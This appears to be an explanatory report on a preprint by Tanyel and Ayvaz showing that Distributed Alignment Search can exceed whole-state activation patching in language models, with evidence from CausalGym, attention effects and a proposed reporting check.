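Another group of exceptions shows that the result depends on the loss. In 27 of the cases where a single direction could exceed the total effect but DAS did not, the base answer was always "ever", and the models gave it a probability of less than 1%. Lowering that probability further would raise the log odds but hardly reduce the cross-entropy, so training on this loss would do little to lower it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz added every pair in reverse, so that "ever" was also the source answer, this difference between DAS and the best direction disappeared.

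### Other explanations for the excess

Whole-state patching might have a small effect because it also copies a second feature that pushes the model back toward its original answer. CausalGym's agreement pairs often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as on the original pairs for those tasks. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the change of noun as the cause, but not a feature of the plural form that always accompanies number.

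Overfitting could also explain why a learned direction exceeds the total effect. On indirect object identification, DAS exceeded the total effect on unseen templates in all 13 cases with two names. On RAVEL's held-out prompts, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where the best direction could exceed it. But testing on new pairs removes only the part of the effect that is specific to the training examples. A direction that shifts the answer in the same way for every example will also shift it on new pairs.

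Larger changes in the test data reduced the excess. A sentiment direction trained on movie reviews and tested on other templates reached a median of 0.83 times the total effect. On grammar tests with different constructions, the median was 0.45. In about half of these cases, even the best direction no longer exceeded the total effect, so there was less excess for DAS to find.

Longer training and larger subspaces made little difference. Final cross-entropy was about the same after ten passes through the data as after one. Nearly every case that showed an excess with one dimension also showed one with 2 to 64 dimensions. In theory, if all pairs share one gradient direction, the maximum is the same for every subspace smaller than the whole state.

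### Sites inside the network

Patching one token inside the network usually leaves other routes from input to output open, so the whole-state effect there is no longer known in advance. It can exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the layer 15 states at the adjective and verb of a movie review produced 121.7% of the total effect. A learned direction should therefore be compared with the whole-state effect at its own site.

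Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect for 78 tasks in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. They patched the last token of each part of the sentence in every second layer. At 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching. The median excess at those sites was 14% of the total effect.

A site might matter only in combination with another, so they also measured how much each site added when patched together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. They used the training pairs to choose the more favourable of the two measurements and called this the effect in the site's best context. DAS exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 sites, and the excess made up 51% to 64% of its summed effect, depending on the model.

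At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the answer although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even in its best context. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites off-route. The median effect of DAS there was 4% of the total effect, and nine in ten effects were below 43%. From the output alone, such an effect looks like one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

Two features at an off-route site might also cancel each other, with DAS picking up only one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect, which was close to zero at these sites. The net effect shows how much the site contributes to the change in the answer, but the network might still compute two opposing signals there. That possibility was also hard to exclude in the dispute over GPT-2's MLP.

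### How a patch can redirect attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. An attention head computes a score from each token's state, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information from each token reaches the last one. Let a be the gradient of an earlier token's score with respect to its state. Whole-state patching changes that score by about a · Δ, and patching along d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ).

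As before, if a and Δ are perpendicular, the whole-state patch leaves the score unchanged, but patching along the direction halfway between them raises it by half the product of their lengths. If the head normally gives the token a weight of 1%, raising the score by 4.6 increases the weight to about 50%. Patching a single direction can therefore create a strong connection between two tokens that whole-state patching leaves weakly connected.

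Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with all later attention weights fixed at their base-run values. This removed 58% of DAS's summed excess over whole-state patching, but 10% of whole-state patching's own summed effect. At off-route sites, it removed 75% of the DAS effect.

One example is the word "cherished" in the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching at that word moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, while DAS moved it by 86%. With attention fixed, DAS also moved it by only 9%.

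The DAS effect depended more on attention in some tasks than in others. Holding attention fixed removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect on tasks with words like "any" and on tasks that test whether a later phrase needs an object, but only 16% to 26% on agreement tasks.

### Choosing the right target

A target-aimed objective can still produce the excess inside the network if its target is the total effect. One site usually produces only part of that effect, so the search has to find the rest elsewhere. With a squared error aimed at the total effect, DAS exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 9% of the total effect, nearly as much as the 11% with cross-entropy at the same sites. CDAS has a similar problem because its target is the source run's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz found off-route effects at 3,720 sites with CDAS, 4,354 with the squared error and 4,300 with cross-entropy.

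Setting the target of the squared-error loss to each site's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess. Minimising this loss reduces the excess almost by definition, so the reduction is weak evidence that the new direction is the one the network uses.

Their comparison of untrained directions is more informative. Summed over sites, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. An untrained direction can therefore have a larger effect than whole-state patching if it combines how the state changes with how the output responds.

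Restricting the candidate directions could also help. Suppose every pair changes a 2,048-dimensional state along the same direction, at 80° to the gradient. A search over all directions can reach 3.38 times the whole-state effect. Confining the search to the span of that direction and seven random ones lowers the expected maximum to about 1.03 times. Tanyel and Ayvaz derive this result from the first-order theory and do not test the restriction as a training method.

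### CausalGym's ranking

CausalGym reports whole-state patching as a baseline, so Tanyel and Ayvaz could divide the published scores by the baseline score. DAS scored higher than the baseline in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other six methods did so in 112 of 1,740 entries.

Some of the gap between DAS and those methods came from the swapped token positions in the released code. The swap has no effect on the ten tasks where the positions always match. On the other 19 tasks, the positions differ in 12% to 100% of the training pairs, and the code then reads the wrong token or the padding that fills out a shorter sentence.

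Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and reran the code on five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. On the 19 tasks, the median score for difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching. The theory predicts both results. If the state changes along a single direction, difference of means has the same first-order effect as patching the whole state, and only a method that rewards larger effects should consistently exceed that effect.

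CausalGym scores each method at the part of the sentence where it does best in each layer, so DAS's lead might still be justified if it found better sites. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models. Whole-state patching, in its best context, did about as well at the sites where DAS scored highest as at its own best sites. DAS's lead therefore came from larger effects at equally good sites.

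The maps also supported one of Arora and colleagues' main findings. They had inferred that, in the task with "any", Pythia-1b moves the negation from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. The largest whole-state effects followed the same path. But DAS still had its largest effect at "No" up to layer 8. From layer 6, using DAS at "No" shifted the answer by 110% to 140% of the total effect, while whole-state patching at the same position shifted it by at most 6%. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of the DAS effect.

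### The sentiment direction that scored 109.8%

In Pythia-1.4b, patching Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction had appeared to have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Their code trained the direction by patching only the adjective, but the published score came from patching every position in a layer. They also reported the score from the best layer, and the test sets had fewer than 30 prompts, so chance could have raised the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on seven models, with three random starts each, and calculated 95% intervals that account for the choice of layer.

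| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 62.1–102.6% |
| Pythia-160m | 109.9% | 80.6–132.8% |
| Pythia-410m | 198.8% | 91.9–271.0% |
| Pythia-1b | 84.1% | 56.3–108.5% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 114.7% | 85.0–137.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124.9% | 81.8–160.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.0% | 69.5–87.3% |

Both the published 109.8% and 100%, the score for patching the whole state, lie well within the interval for Pythia-1.4b, so the published score is not reliable evidence that the learned effect exceeds 100%. The result for Pythia-410m is less clear. Its interval includes 100% only because of a small-sample correction, and Tanyel and Ayvaz chose this kind of interval after seeing the model's first run.

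### Benchmarks that measure accuracy

Some of the excess shows up in accuracy, but not all of it. Just before the output, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases with an excess. Inside the network, it was more accurate at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, with a median accuracy of 33% against 16%. A method can therefore score highest on a benchmark like MIB either because it locates a variable better or because it pushes the output further than the network does.

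Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing the entries that beat DAS in the 2025 shared task with whole-state patching. The comparison would be less useful for RAVEL's isolation questions, which whole-state patching is bound to fail. Scores for circuits can also penalise better candidates. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons between circuits of equal size, depending on the discovery method, a standard score gave the better rating to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

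### A three-step reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
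3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed. The table shows the results of this check for DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of the total effect. The last row uses a different template, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

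| Site | DAS | Whole state, best context | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 12% |

Whole-state patching has a larger effect at "sweet" in layer 8 than at "cherished" in layer 10, although the DAS effects alone suggest the opposite order of importance. At the off-route site in the last row, attention explains little of the effect, so fixing attention can't replace the comparison with whole-state patching. A ratio below 1, as at layer 2, isn't evidence against a direction, because the site may need another part of the sentence to have its full effect.

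Once researchers have chosen the best context, the check requires at most five patched runs per test pair and site, and no gradients. Tanyel and Ayvaz released a library, OwnEffect, that performs the check on a direction from any method.

### Limits of the theory and the check

The preprint is recent, so other groups have had little time to repeat its measurements or reply to it. The proof checker Lean verified the theory's first-order statements, but it can't verify measurements on trained models or show that the linear approximation is accurate.

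Just before the output, the approximation worked well except in Gemma-2-9B, which limits how large its final scores can become. In that model, the best direction on the test pairs exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, and in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit. Inside the network, the theory was much less accurate. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and the theory only partly predicted which sites would exceed it most. The reporting check does not depend on the approximation because it compares measured effects.

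The evidence from inside the network comes mainly from small models and single directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but on only three grammar tasks. In those models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 1,322 of 1,352 sites. They tested no instruction-tuned models, and their results apply to interchanges, not to steering.

The whole-state reference can also miss a real contribution, because even in its best context it covers at most two parts of the sentence, and only the last token of each. If the network stores the same information in three places and the answer changes only when all three change, the check could mark all three places as off-route.

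The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction belongs to the variable. In the three-neuron network, the disputed direction changes the output by 4, as much as the whole state does, so its ratio is 1 and there is no excess to detect. The best direction in that network would change the output by 8.3. In GPT-2 small, the ratio is above 1 for the disputed MLP direction, but also for the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to discount part of an effect, but not enough reason to reject the direction.
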